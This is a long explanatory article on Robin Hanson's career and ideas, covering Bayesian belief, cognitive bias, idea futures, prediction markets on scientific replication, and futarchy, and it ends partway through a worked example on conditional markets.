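# Robin Hanson and early rationalist thinking: prediction markets, bias and the Overcoming Bias blog

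## Who Robin Hanson is, and the concepts his work relies on

Robin Hanson (born 1959) is an American economist at George Mason University in Virginia. Since 1988 he has argued that people who want to know whether a disputed claim is true should open a market where anyone can bet on it, and use the price to judge how likely the claim is to be true. In November 2006 he started Overcoming Bias, a blog about why people hold false beliefs and how they might hold fewer. The other main writer was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist of artificial intelligence. The rationalist community grew out of their readership. It is a loose network of people and institutions that try to apply probability theory and the psychology of error to their own thinking.

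In *Robin D. Hanson*, the short biography on his university page, Hanson says he has more than ninety academic publications, on subjects including group health insurance, wiretaps and the origin of life. He came to economics late, after physics, philosophy of science and computer programming, and this background explains much about his ideas.

### From physics to economics

Hanson earned a physics degree at the University of California, Irvine, in 1981 and two master's degrees at the University of Chicago in 1984, one in physics and one in the philosophy of science. He then left academia for nine years. His curriculum vitae, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists work on machine learning at Lockheed's Artificial Intelligence Center from 1984 to 1989 and on Bayesian statistics at NASA's Ames Research Center until 1993. At NASA he, John Stutz and Peter Cheeseman worked on software that sorts data into classes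 by the rules of probability. So, unlike most social scientists, he came to know Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability on new evidence, by using it in software.

Hanson worked as a research programmer, a job he described to Henry Oliver in *Robin Hanson, interview* as "kind of the bottom of the line" in a laboratory, supporting the researchers. While at NASA he sat in on Stanford classes in economics and computer science without paying or enrolling, partly to see what the fields were like from inside. His hobby was inventing institutions, such as new ways to buy medical care, enforce the law, and find criticism of published claims. Hardly anyone with influence listened, which he attributes in *Robin D. Hanson*, an older personal page, to his lack of contacts and credentials.

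In 1993, aged 34 and with two children under three, Hanson gave up his salary to begin a doctorate in social science at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). His wife, a therapist, stood to lose her clients by the move. He told Oliver that the decision was closer to desperation than inspiration. He thought the odds were against him, since most people who start a doctorate are never offered a tenure-track post. He chose economics partly because, as he explained to Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, many of the topics he cared about could pass as economics, and he "tried to turn my hobby into a career".

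Caltech suited the hobby because Hanson assisted John Ledyard and David Porter there, who designed institutions for government agencies and tested them in laboratory experiments. Researchers in that field work on the assumption that people respond to the rules they face, so someone who dislikes the results of an auction or an election should look at its rules before blaming the participants. *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, his thesis (Hanson, 1997), examined four cases where simple theory and simple intuition conflict, including why people continue to disagree. He defended it in June 1997, did two years of health-policy research at Berkeley, and joined the economics faculty at George Mason in 1999 (George Mason University, *Robin D Hanson*). He has stayed there since, and was also affiliated with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute until it closed in 2024.

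### The circle before the blog

Hanson spent his programming years among people who expected nanotechnology and artificial intelligence to remake the world. Ars Electronica's *Idea Futures*, a 1995 account of his work for an Austrian prize in computer art, says he left Chicago in 1984 to join this "community of idealistic techies." He was also drawn to the work some of them were doing on a standard for hypertext publishing (documents joined by links), which they hoped would change how scholars argue. It would have let readers find every criticism of an archived work and filter what to read by other readers' ratings. Links on the World Wide Web, which arrived a few years later, run only one way, so someone reading a page can't see which other pages criticize it.

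Hanson consulted from 1988 to 1991 for Xanadu, the company building this system, and its employees took part in an early betting market there in 1990. But in 1988, just as the money came in, he began to doubt how well his friends had thought their vision through. He looked for other ways to improve public argument, which led him to the betting markets.

A second meeting place was the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto, which aimed to prepare the world for future technologies. Hanson (1990) signed *Could Gambling Save Science* as a visiting researcher there, while giving a NASA e-mail address. The connection lasted, and the institute's *Idea Futures Activity at the 2000 Senior Associates Gathering* (2000) lists Hanson among those on hand to help attendees bet money on their opinions about technology.

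The third group, the Extropians, was stranger. They were mostly American and mostly libertarian, gathered around the English-born philosopher Max More, and they hoped to abolish death, settle space and copy human minds into computers. *The Extropian Creed* dates their magazine to 1988, with a first print run of fifty copies, and their e-mail list to 1991. They were few even at the height of press interest. In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper The Observer, McClellan (1995) counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people following the list. McClellan placed Hanson first among the magazine's thinkers, for his betting markets and his writing on what an economy of copied minds would be like.

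Hanson had been on the list since 1991, but he declined the label Extropian along with every other "ism". He called himself "not a joiner" on his personal page and summed up his politics as "I don't know", adding that most people seemed far too confident in theirs. He particularly disliked groups whose members keep their criticisms private so that opponents can't use them.

Yudkowsky reached the same list as a teenager. In November 1996 he wrote to a stranger whom Fortune magazine had interviewed about nanotechnology, explaining that the Extropians had talked of getting in touch but nobody had bothered (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Nanotechnology*). He was seventeen, as *PS* (Yudkowsky, 1999) gives his birth date as 11 September 1979. Ten days before the letter, by the dates in Timelines' *Timeline of the rationality community*, he had finished the first version of an essay on the "singularity", a predicted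 point at which minds smarter than human ones take over making progress. He never attended college, according to Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*.

It is unclear exactly when Yudkowsky and Hanson first spoke, but they were arguing by September 1998. Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, had invited 34 people to criticise the singularity idea as the novelist Vernor Vinge had stated it. Thirteen sent comments, and a two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians list. Yudkowsky maintained that a machine able to improve itself would not grow like anything familiar. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, asked what Yudkowsky's conclusions were based on, if not comparison with other growing systems. Yudkowsky answered, in effect, that he had designed the thing and this was how he thought it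 would work. A week later Hanson (1998), in *Re: Singularity*, listed possible comparisons, including the evolution of the biosphere, the growth of cities and the record of AI research itself, and asked which of them Yudkowsky would accept. If he accepted none, Hanson asked him to state his theory concisely and give the evidence for it. Ten years later they still disagreed about much the same thing.

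In 2000 Yudkowsky started a mailing list, SL4, for the most startling technological ideas, and the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded that July. The memoir *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* describes SL4 as an offshoot of the Extropians list whose main topic was the safety of human-level AI. The community was still small. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, recalls speaking at a Foresight gathering in the autumn of 2000 directly before Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. Five of the people Hanson invited to discuss the singularity in 1998 also appear on the list of Overcoming Bias contributors that Timelines takes from one of the blog's earliest snapshots: Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Hal Finney, Peter McCluskey and Anders Sandberg.

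### Belief, evidence and price

People in this circle used numbers to express how strongly they believed things. Hanson is a customer of Alcor, a company that freezes the dead in the hope that later medicine will revive them, and he put his chance of living for thousands of years as a result at more than 5%. This figure is a degree of belief, a measure of how strongly he expects the event given what he knows. It cannot be a frequency, like the one in six for rolling a four on a fair die, because nobody has ever revived a frozen person.

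Such a number can be given meaning by asking what bet a person would take. Someone who believes in an event to degree 5% should pay up to five cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it happens. Bets also show why degrees of belief have to obey the rules of probability. Suppose a man gives 60% to rain tomorrow and 60% to no rain. By his own estimates, he should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket on each. If he buys both, he spends $1.20 and gets back one dollar, so he loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

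Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, tells such a believer how to respond to evidence. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E it reads:

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

The left side is the probability of H once E is known. For example, a laboratory announces a surprising effect, and a reader gives it a 10% chance of being real. A second laboratory then repeats the experiment. The repeat has an 80% chance of succeeding if the effect is real, and a 5% chance of succeeding by luck if it is not. The probability that the effect is real and the repeat succeeds is therefore 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08, and the probability that the effect is not real but the repeat succeeds anyway is 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045. If the repeat succeeds, the reader's probability that the effect is real rises to 0.08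 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%.

The 10% she started from is her prior, the probability she held before the new information arrived. A more sceptical reader who began at 1% sees the same successful repeat, applies the same rule, and ends at 14%. If a third laboratory, working independently, also succeeds, the first reader moves to about 97% and the sceptic to about 72%. The evidence brings their estimates closer, but slowly, and in the meantime neither has made a mistake in arithmetic. A serious question in Hanson's theory of disagreement is whether two honest people may start from different priors.

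A Bayesian, in this literature, is an idealised reasoner who does all this perfectly. Hanson, who does not suppose that people reason this way, told Horgan that Bayesian updating is "a fine model of ideal belief change", a standard for measuring how far real people stray from it.

Measuring how far a forecaster goes astray takes a record of many forecasts, because a single one proves very little. If she gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, her forecast may still have been right. But if she says 70% on a hundred different days, it should rain on about seventy of them. This match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a man who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

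The last concept is the prediction market, which turns beliefs into a price by letting people trade contracts whose payout depends on an outcome. For example, a contract might pay one dollar if the third laboratory's repeat succeeds and nothing if it fails. If the contract trades at 64 cents, a trader who thinks success 80% likely expects to gain 16 cents on each one, so she buys, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks success 50% likely sells, which pushes the price down. The price settles where neither side wants to trade further, and an onlooker can read a price of 64 cents as a probability of 64%.

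A price read as a probability is approximate, because traders with more money or more appetite for risk move the price further than others do. A long wait for payment also lowers the price. If savings earn 4% a year and the contract pays a dollar after ten years, even a certain payout is worth about 68 cents today, so a price of 68 cents would mean near certainty.

### Systematic error

A cognitive bias is a tendency in human judgment to err in a particular way rather than at random. If a bathroom scale shows a slightly different weight each time, its error is random, and averaging many readings removes most of it. If the scale always shows two kilograms too much, it has a bias, and the average will also be two kilograms too high.

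The standard evidence comes from the Israeli psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose 1974 article *Judgment under Uncertainty* summarised several years of experiments. To test for overconfidence, researchers asked people to estimate unfamiliar quantities by naming a range that they were 98% sure contained the true value. Well-calibrated people would miss 2% of the time. In most of the studies that Tversky and Kahneman reviewed, the true value fell outside the range about 30% of the time.

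Wishful thinking is different from overconfidence, although the two often occur together. A couple opening a restaurant may know how many restaurants fail and still put their own chance of surviving at 95%, because they want to succeed. Wishful thinking leads people to expect what they want, whereas an overconfident person can be just as unreasonably sure of bad news. Tversky and Kahneman argued that the biases in their article came from the mental shortcuts people use to judge probabilities, and would remain in someone who had no stake in the answer.

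They also found that paying people to be right did not always help. In one experiment they spun a wheel of fortune, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number it showed, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who had seen it stop at 65. Rewards for accuracy did not reduce the effect. This is a problem for anyone, including Hanson, who hopes that money alone will cure bias, though the experiment did not let other people profit from a person's mistake, as a market does.

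People usually don't catch such errors by themselves. To find out whether they are overconfident, they would have to write down forecasts, group them by stated probability and count how many came true, and hardly anyone does this unprompted. Overcoming Bias' *About* page lists overconfidence and wishful thinking among the blog's targets and adds another bias, the belief that we have already corrected for the others "when we have done no such thing". If that is right, people who sincerely resolve to think more carefully may remain just as biased but become more satisfied with their thinking. Hanson's markets, his theory of disagreement and his blog all start from the question of what would make people more accurate if they err systematically and do not notice.

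## Bets on scientific questions, 1988 to 1996

Hanson first proposed his betting markets as a way to make science more accurate. He called markets on disputed questions of science, technology or policy "idea futures", after corn futures, and on his web page about them he dates the idea to autumn 1988. The fullest statement is *Could Gambling Save Science*, which he wrote for a gambling conference in London in August 1990. It did not appear in an academic journal until 1995, according to his bibliography, *Idea Futures Publications*.

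### Being popular and being right

Hanson complained that academics win publications, grants and tenure by impressing other academics now, and that it matters much less whether their claims hold up later. He asked readers to imagine a manufacturing industry in which anonymous makers of similar goods voted on each proposed product, at no risk to themselves, and the inventors they approved prospered even if the product turned out to be useless. He conceded that being right eventually brings some credit, but saying "I told you so" does little to help a researcher who has already failed to get tenure. He exempted the most experimental fields from this criticism, because their results come back fast enough to show who is usually right.

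Hanson's evidence was mostly other critics' books and a few stories, and he acknowledged that his complaint might be sour grapes. His account of what a better reward would do is more original. It would give credit to people who back a claim before others accept it, with more credit for less popular claims. It would also take credit away from people who back claims that fail, since otherwise a shrewd academic would back everything. A bet does all of this. When the odds put a claim at 20%, a dollar bet on it gains four dollars if the claim holds up, a dollar bet against it gains 25 cents if the claim fails, and whoever is wrong loses the dollar.

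Betting on scientific disputes was an old idea. Hanson quotes a challenge from about 1651 in which chemical physicians, whom the medical establishment kept out of teaching, proposed a bet of 300 florins. The two sides would divide 200 or 500 poor patients by lot, each treat half, and compare the number of funerals.

### Coupons, judges and lotteries

Suppose John bets Mary $5 at even odds that it will rain on Monday, and each gives $5 to a friend to hold. Hanson replaced the friend with a bank. The bank sells anyone a pair of coupons for $10, one marked "$10 if rain" and the other "$10 if not rain". Exactly one of them will be worth $10, so the bank takes no risk, and it can pay interest on the money in the meantime. Mary, who expects a dry day, buys a pair and sells the rain coupon. If rain coupons trade at $3.20, the market's estimate of the chance of rain is 32%, and Mary has in effect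 paid $6.80 for a coupon that pays $10 if she is right. The bank also buys back complete pairs for $10, which keeps the two prices consistent. If they added up to $9.50, someone would buy one of each and hand the pair in for a 50-cent profit.

The stake can be stock instead of cash. In a 1992 version for the Extropians' magazine, Hanson has the bank split a share of General Motors into two coupons, "one share if A" and "one share if not A". The holder of a coupon earns the return on the stock while waiting for the answer. If the "one share if A" coupon trades for a fifth of a share, the probability of A is 20%, whether the answer is due next month or in thirty years. A long wait therefore lowers the price much less than it would if the coupons paid in dollars.

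Scientific claims are harder to check than rain, so an author words each claim and a judging organisation agrees in advance to give a verdict on a set date. The verdict can be a percentage. If the judges find 98% in favour of a claim, its coupons pay 98% of face value. The judges' fee comes out of the coupons, so anyone still holding them on the judging date pays part of it. Hanson wanted this to give traders a reason to sell early, once the answer had become obvious, and he hoped that most questions would never reach a judge.

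Hanson proposed an "audit lottery" for markets too small to pay a judge. Suppose John and Mary's $10 is the whole market. The rules let judges take at most 10%, or $1, but the meteorologist wants $5. The bank therefore gambles the $10 on a one-in-five chance of $50. If it loses, the coupons are worthless and nobody needs a verdict. If it wins, the coupons are worth five times as much, and 10% of the pot pays the meteorologist. The holder of the correct coupon has a one-in-five chance of $45, which is worth $9 on average, the same as a $10 coupon after a 10% fee. She has the same incentive to bet honestly, provided that she doesn't mind the extra risk. Traders who do mind could insure themselves by betting on the other side of the lottery.

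The judges might also be biased or corrupt. Traders could choose whose verdicts to bet on, and differences in the price of coupons on the same claim under different judges would show which judges traders distrusted. Hanson also suggested making judges bet part of their fee that a later, better-funded panel would uphold their ruling.

### How a market could pay for research

Hanson's historical example is Alfred Wegener, the German meteorologist who published his theory of continental drift in 1915. Geologists called it impossible, and he died an intellectual outcast in 1930, three decades before the profession accepted it. With idea futures, Wegener could have opened a market on the theory that a panel of geologists would judge in a century, and offered a small bet at odds implying a 20% chance that he was right. His critics would then have had to bet against him to lower that figure or let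 it stand, though it was far higher than they thought the theory deserved. They could no longer have dismissed him with silence or ridicule. Other geologists who privately found the theory plausible could have bought in without saying so in public. If the price rose as evidence came in, Wegener or his children could have sold at a profit.

Nobody subsidises Wegener's market, so it rewards research only as far as his opponents are willing to bet. In a second story, a foundation wants to know the mass of the electron neutrino, a very light particle. It spends millions subsidising markets on the answer instead of choosing a laboratory. The subsidy is a standing offer to buy and sell, which loses money to whoever moves the price towards the eventual verdict. The market price soon implies a 5% chance that the mass is above a certain value. A company called Gung Ho Labs thinks it can find out with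 two researchers, three years and $300,000. By the time it has a result, the price is 4%, and its experiment puts the chance at 0.1% at most. The company keeps quiet and bets against a high mass until the price falls to 2.5%, then publishes and argues its case. When the price reaches 0.7%, it starts to sell its bets, and it comes away with $400,000.

The foundation only had to choose the question. Any laboratory with a method for answering it could collect the subsidy, whatever its reputation, and a laboratory that ran a bad experiment would lose its own money. Hanson called such a subsidy an information prize. *Social Epistemology* printed the paper with comments by three professors, including Arthur Diamond, who found it unclear how a donor would hand out money through the market. Hanson (1995) explained it again in *Reply to Comments on Could Gambling Save Science?* by comparing how the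 same project would fare under three ways of funding it.

Such a market would also have to be very large, judging by the figures in the neutrino story. Gung Ho pays between 96 and 97.5 cents for coupons worth a dollar if the mass is low, and sells them for at most 99.3 cents. It makes about two and a half cents on each, so to earn $400,000 it must buy more than 15 million coupons and tie up about $15 million. A laboratory that overturned the consensus would need far less money, since it could buy its coupons cheaply. But most good research confirms what people already half expect, and would earn little in such a market.

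### Objections and replies

Hanson spends more than half of the paper answering over thirty objections. The obvious one is that hardly anyone would trade. He replied that corn futures thrive even though few people have opinions about the future price of corn, and that even $100 of bets on a question gives the public a visible price and the bettors a reason to be honest. This is a fair defence of markets as a cheap way to learn what informed people think, but it doesn't answer the objection in the case of Gung Ho Labs, which can't recover $300,000 from a market with $100 in it.

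Another objection is that betting suits horse races, which end promptly with a clear winner. Hanson answered that peer review also works worst on vague questions, and that a bettor only needs opinions to converge eventually. He argued that, in theory, two ideal Bayesians who start far apart will agree in the long run if neither is completely certain and both see the same stream of relevant evidence. The two readers with different priors in the replication example were slowly converging in this way. Hanson admitted that the historical argument was weaker. Most questions settled today were once controversial, but it doesn't follow that most old controversies are now settled. Some may have been dropped because their terms stopped making sense. He proposed that historians take a random sample of scientific disputes from past centuries and check how many were settled.

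For questions that might never be settled, Hanson considered adding a third answer, "this question too vague to judge", but saw that it fails when it is unclear whether the question is too vague. He instead relied on traders to estimate the risk that a question would never be settled and to avoid bad questions. The bond angle of a new molecule looks safer to bet on than the nature of consciousness. This approach is sensible, but it leaves out many of the questions people most want answered.

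Hanson worried less about questions that would take years to settle, because people buy forty-year bonds without planning to hold them for forty years. He calculated that the price of a question that takes ten years to settle would move by about 1.5% a day, roughly as much as a share price, which is enough to interest speculators. He was less confident about longer periods, because the profit from being right shrinks when it is spread over decades, and a stubborn trader could keep a price wrong until everyone else gave up.

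Hanson's own fiction suggests that manipulating a betting market is expensive but can work for long enough to matter. In one story, a food manufacturer considers betting to hide the fact that peanut butter is dangerous, and concludes that it would lose its money to anyone who knew better. In another, from 1992, a physics student bets on his own unfashionable theory, and the price stands at around 15% when a senator takes an interest. His university quietly bets against him, the price drops to 2%, and the senator drops the inquiry. The university's money also attracts speculators, who hire people to redo the calculations, and ten years later the student is rich. But he never gets an academic post, and a professor gets the credit for the discovery.

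Hanson couldn't argue away the legal obstacles to betting on science. In 1990 only Britain allowed such bets, and its bookmakers took them mainly for publicity. They preferred bets on UFOs and yetis, and avoided cold fusion as too obscure. Hanson wrote on his web page that the federal regulator of futures markets in the United States wanted a physical trading pit and saw no point in a market without traders who needed to insure against something.

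### Precursors and first trials

Hanson does not claim to have been first. His bibliography lists a 1986 paper by the economist Edward Leamer on buying and selling prices for subjective probabilities, and a 1984 paper by Willem Hofstee that recast empirical research as a series of bets. John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider* imagines a public that bets on science and technology more eagerly than on horses. Economists at the University of Iowa had opened a market on the 1988 presidential election to see whether its prices would beat the opinion polls, and Hanson cites their results as evidence that coupons of his kind work. He wrote that he thought he had "thought the idea through more" than his predecessors, and this looks right for judging fees, lotteries and the rest of the mechanism.

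Hanson ran the first trial at Xanadu, a hypertext company where he consulted. In March 1989 two chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, had announced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature, and laboratories everywhere were trying to repeat it. Hanson invited staff to bet on whether, by the start of 1991, a device smaller than a litre would produce at least a watt more power from such fusion than it consumed. He recalls in his Overcoming Bias post *A 1990 Corporate Prediction Market* that 18 people took part, trading with a paper device on the common-room wall that always quoted a price. The price fell slowly and reached 7% in May 1990. Cold fusion never worked, so the traders were right to doubt it, as most physicists did by then.

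Xanadu's manager, Marc Stiegler, then replaced the question with whether the company would deliver its product before the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping died. He wanted his staff to think about the risk that it wouldn't. The price opened at about 70%. Xanadu lost its parent company's support in 1992, and Deng died in 1997 with the product still undelivered. One bad outcome is weak evidence that the price was too high, but a former employee who commented on the post gave a plausible reason for the optimism. All the active traders were software developers, who could see how the programming was going but not what was happening at the parent company. Their bets were not anonymous, so a developer who bet against the product had to do so in front of his colleagues.

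Hanson calls this the earliest market he knows of that existed mainly because people who weren't trading wanted the information in its price. The Iowa election market could also reasonably be called the first.

Hanson next designed a board game in which players trade on the solution to a murder as clues come out, but he couldn't sell it. He then spent so long on the internal features of a play-money e-mail game that he never got it going. The version that succeeded came from a group of computer scientists and others who had read his 1992 article and met weekly in a student bar at the University of Calgary. According to Ars Electronica, two of them, Sean Morgan and Mark James, told Hanson on 31 July 1994 that they had started on a web version, and they had it working in just over two weeks. They announced it to the Extropians in September. Players could soon add their own questions, and by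 April 1995 the game had more than 600 players. A department head at the laboratory where Morgan and James built it called it "a cheap way to get the opinions of 600 people".

The game won the Austrian prize in 1995 and later took the name Foresight Exchange. On a page he began in June 1996, Hanson eventually reported over 1,500 players and 200 questions. He thought the odds were often too optimistic, though decent for a market without real money.

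### Markets on whether studies replicate

For years after this, science had no regular supply of questions that were both important and quick to settle. The replication crisis provided one in the 2010s, when psychologists and economists began repeating published experiments in bulk, with larger samples. Each repeat had a yes-or-no result within months. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, a study of markets on a Pentagon research programme, credits Hanson with first suggesting markets on scientific studies.

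*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled the results of prediction markets that four replication projects ran alongside their experiments. Researchers first estimated, in a survey, the probability that each study would replicate. They then received tokens, which the organisers later exchanged for money, and traded contracts for ten days or two weeks. Each contract paid out if the replication found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. An automated market maker of Hanson's design set the prices. Traders could read the original paper and the replication plan. Gordon and colleagues counted a market as right if its final price was at least 50% for a study that replicated, or below 50% for one that didn't.

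A fifth set of markets covered 28 classic experiments on social psychology and decision-making, which students at the University of Hong Kong repeated. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026) report that 64 people traded in the first round and 50 in the second, with $50 each. The table combines both reports.

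| Project | Studies forecast | Replicated | Average final price | Market right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 40 | 38% | 56% | 70% | 58% |
| Experimental Economics Replication Project | 18 | 61% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 64% | 75% | 67% |
| Social Science Replication Project | 21 | 62% | 63% | 86% | 86% |
| Hong Kong classics | 28 | 57% | 70% | 64% | 64% |

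Across the first four projects, the markets were right 73% of the time and the surveys 66%. When the fourth came out, one of Hanson's George Mason colleagues took it as proof that gambling could save science, in the Marginal Revolution post *Gambling Can Save Science* (2018).

The table supports a more modest conclusion, that researchers clearly know something about which findings in their field are solid. But in the project that prompted the celebration, the survey did exactly as well as the market, so asking people would have been enough. In economics the market was right about 11 of 18 studies, and assuming that all of them would replicate would have been right just as often. On average, traders in every project also overestimated the chance that findings would replicate, though only slightly in the fourth.

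A simple rule based on p-values predicts replication about as well as the markets. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no real effect. In the pooled data, original findings with p-values below 0.005 replicated 74% of the time, and weaker ones 28%. A forecaster who predicted that only the findings below 0.005 would replicate would have been right between 72% and 74% of the time. Market prices carry more information than this rule, since they correlate with outcomes at 0.58 against 0.46, but it is doubtful that the difference justifies the cost of running a market. Chandrashekar and colleagues, whose own markets correlated with outcomes at only 0.43, also doubt that the markets' smaller advantage over surveys justifies that cost.

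The largest test came from SCORE, a programme that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA started in 2019 to find faster ways of judging social science. Its teams forecast the replicability of 3,000 papers. Mody and colleagues checked the forecasts against 37 completed replications in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*. The markets were right 73% of the time, against 68% for small groups that discussed each paper by a set procedure. Both methods had a 76% chance of ranking a study that replicated above one that didn't. Across all the replications, 49% of 164 papers held up, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

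SCORE also tested three automated systems, including a market whose traders were all programs, and all three failed to distinguish replicable claims from the rest. The systems came from a programme designed in 2019, so this is weak evidence about current AI. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) let people trade alongside software agents trained on 402 earlier replications. On 30 new studies, the mixed markets mostly matched or beat agent-only markets, except in marketing and education, but the agents had performed poorly on their own.

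These markets test the forecasting half of Hanson's proposal. In each case, someone other than the traders had already chosen and paid for the replication, and the traders had about $50 at stake. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?*, a paper from the SCORE forecasters, repeats his suggestion that funders could use markets to pay for answers without choosing research groups. None of the markets in the table were used this way, and none involved a lab like Hanson's hypothetical Gung Ho Labs.

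### Whether betting could harm science

If the funding half did work, it might damage things that science depends on, such as openness. Gung Ho Labs profits by knowing something that others don't, so it has to hide its result while it buys. Hanson replies that the secrecy is brief, because a trader profits only when everyone else is convinced and so has a reason to publish and explain the result. He concedes that a trader may hold back a finding whose implications are unclear, but he thinks academics already do this with ideas too small to make a paper.

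A bet also gives a scientist a new reason to want a particular answer. *Prediction Markets for Science*, an essay from the rationalist community, extends Hanson's idea to experiments nobody has run yet. One reader worried that a group with money on its own hypothesis would publish papers biased in its favor. Hanson had answered that academics' careers already depend on their theories. But colleagues know which theories a scientist supports, and they might not know about his bets, because Hanson's design lets people trade anonymously, with private records that only criminal investigators can demand. Hanson took sabotage more seriously. Someone might wreck an accelerator to delay a result, or kill patients to slant a medical trial. For the rare claims where this was a real danger, he would have accepted limits on how much anyone could stake.

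Another reader of the essay objected on more philosophical grounds, arguing that sport has explicit rules, quick feedback and unambiguous results, while science has none of these. Betting could therefore work only for the small part of science that resembles sport, such as replication. Hanson replied that scientists already have to turn vague ideas into definite tests to write a paper, and that a market could reuse this work. This is true of experiments but much less clear for the earlier stage, when researchers are still deciding which concepts to use, and a field that paid its members through bets might neglect that stage.

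A third reader asked what a market adds if a question becomes clear enough to bet on only after scientists have decided that the study is worth doing. In Holzmeister and colleagues' *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* (2025), traders bet first, and the prices determined which experiments the researchers repeated.

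## Conditional bets and futarchy, from 1999

A conditional bet stands only if a stated condition is met. Otherwise, both sides get their stakes back. Organisers need such a rule when prices decide which experiments researchers repeat, because a bet on an experiment that nobody repeats has no result to settle it. Hanson saw that two conditional bets with opposite conditions could show which of two choices traders expect to turn out better. He called this a decision market. He then proposed that countries choose their policies this way, under a form of government he named futarchy.

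### How a conditional bet works

Suppose a government wants to know whether moving troops to a border would make war more likely. In *Conditional Markets*, his slides for a 2002 talk, Hanson splits a dollar into four contracts. Each pays a dollar in one case: war after a troop move, peace after a troop move, war without a move, or peace without a move. A bank can sell the set of four for a dollar without risk, just as it could sell the pair of rain coupons for $10.

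Ann buys 30 sets for $30, and Ben buys 70 sets for $70. Ann gives Ben her 30 contracts on peace after a move, and he gives her his 70 contracts on war after a move. If the troops move and war follows, Ann holds 100 winning contracts and makes a profit of $70. If the troops move and peace holds, Ben holds 100 winning contracts and makes a profit of $30. If the troops stay where they are, Ann and Ben still hold all their contracts for that case, and each gets back what they paid. They have bet on war at odds that imply a 30% chance, and the bet counts only if the troops move.

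Swapping the other contracts in the same way makes a bet that counts only if the troops stay. If traders settle on 30% in the first market and 10% in the second, they think war is 20 percentage points more likely if the troops move than if they stay. On his web page *Policy Markets*, Hanson prefers such contracts because they avoid the paperwork of cancelling bets. The outcome can also be a quantity, such as a share price. If the going rate for "one share if the board fires the chief executive" is "$80 if the board fires the chief executive", traders estimate that a share would be worth $80 after a firing.

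On the same page, Hanson complained that traders in the Iowa election markets bet on who would win, not on what would happen afterward. In 1996 Iowa came closer to what he wanted when it opened markets on each party's share of the presidential vote, conditional on the Republicans nominating Bob Dole, Lamar Alexander or another candidate. In *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems*, Berg and Rietz (2003) argue that Republicans could have used the prices to help choose their nominee.

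### Vote on values, bet on beliefs

Hanson set out the general idea in "Decision Markets", a short article in a computing magazine in 1999. In slides for a talk that October, also titled *Decision Markets*, Hanson (1999) described policy advice as an industry in which academics, journalists and advocates tell people what their choices will lead to. He proposed asking speculators instead, for example about what the crime rate would be with and without gun control. He expected the obstacles to be legal and cultural.

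In 2000 he extended this from advising to governing. *Futarchy* describes a scheme in which citizens would still elect representatives, but the representatives would define a measure of national welfare and oversee its calculation afterward. A proposed policy would become law whenever betting market prices clearly implied that it would raise this measure. The measure could start from GDP and add health, leisure, inequality, happiness and the environment. Hanson called the scheme ideologically neutral because it could lead to extreme socialism or a minimal state, depending on what voters wanted and what speculators thought would deliver it.

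Hanson's case for futarchy has three parts. First, he argues that poor countries are poor largely because they adopt bad policies, often when somebody knew better at the time. Putting those people in charge wouldn't solve the problem, because they would start to serve themselves and would soon stop being the experts. Second, it isn't hard to tell a rich and satisfied nation from a poor and miserable one in hindsight, so bets on national welfare can be settled. Third, betting markets collect information better than other institutions do, because people who know little either stay out or lose their money.

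The full paper, *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (Hanson, 2013), took much longer to reach a journal. In it, Hanson works through three scenarios and thirty-three design issues, and ends with a specific design. He describes his method as engineering, because he wanted a design plausible enough to deserve a more realistic prototype and did not try to prove that it would work.

A writer in Scientific American called this sort of enthusiasm hyperbolic. In *Colorful Character Again*, Hanson asked what was hyperbolic about following the advice of markets that are consistently more accurate. But a market can accurately predict what will follow a decision and still be a bad guide to whether to make it.

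### The firm that should fire its chief

Suppose a firm is equally likely to be in a good or a bad state. Its chief executive is mediocre, and replacing him would add 10 to the firm's value in either state. The board knows which state the firm is in, but traders do not. Like many boards, it mostly fires people when the firm is doing badly.

| State of the firm | Value with the old chief | Value with a new chief | Chance that the board fires him |
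|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 100 | 110 | 10% |
| Bad | 40 | 50 | 90% |

A firm would be worth 80 on average if it always fired its chief executive and 70 if it always kept him, yet conditional share prices can make firing him look harmful. Traders price in what the board's decision would reveal about the firm. Nine in ten firings happen when the firm is in a bad state, so a share bought on condition that he is fired is worth 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 110 = 56. If the board keeps him, the firm is probably healthy, and the share is worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94. Firing him therefore appears to destroy 38 of value.

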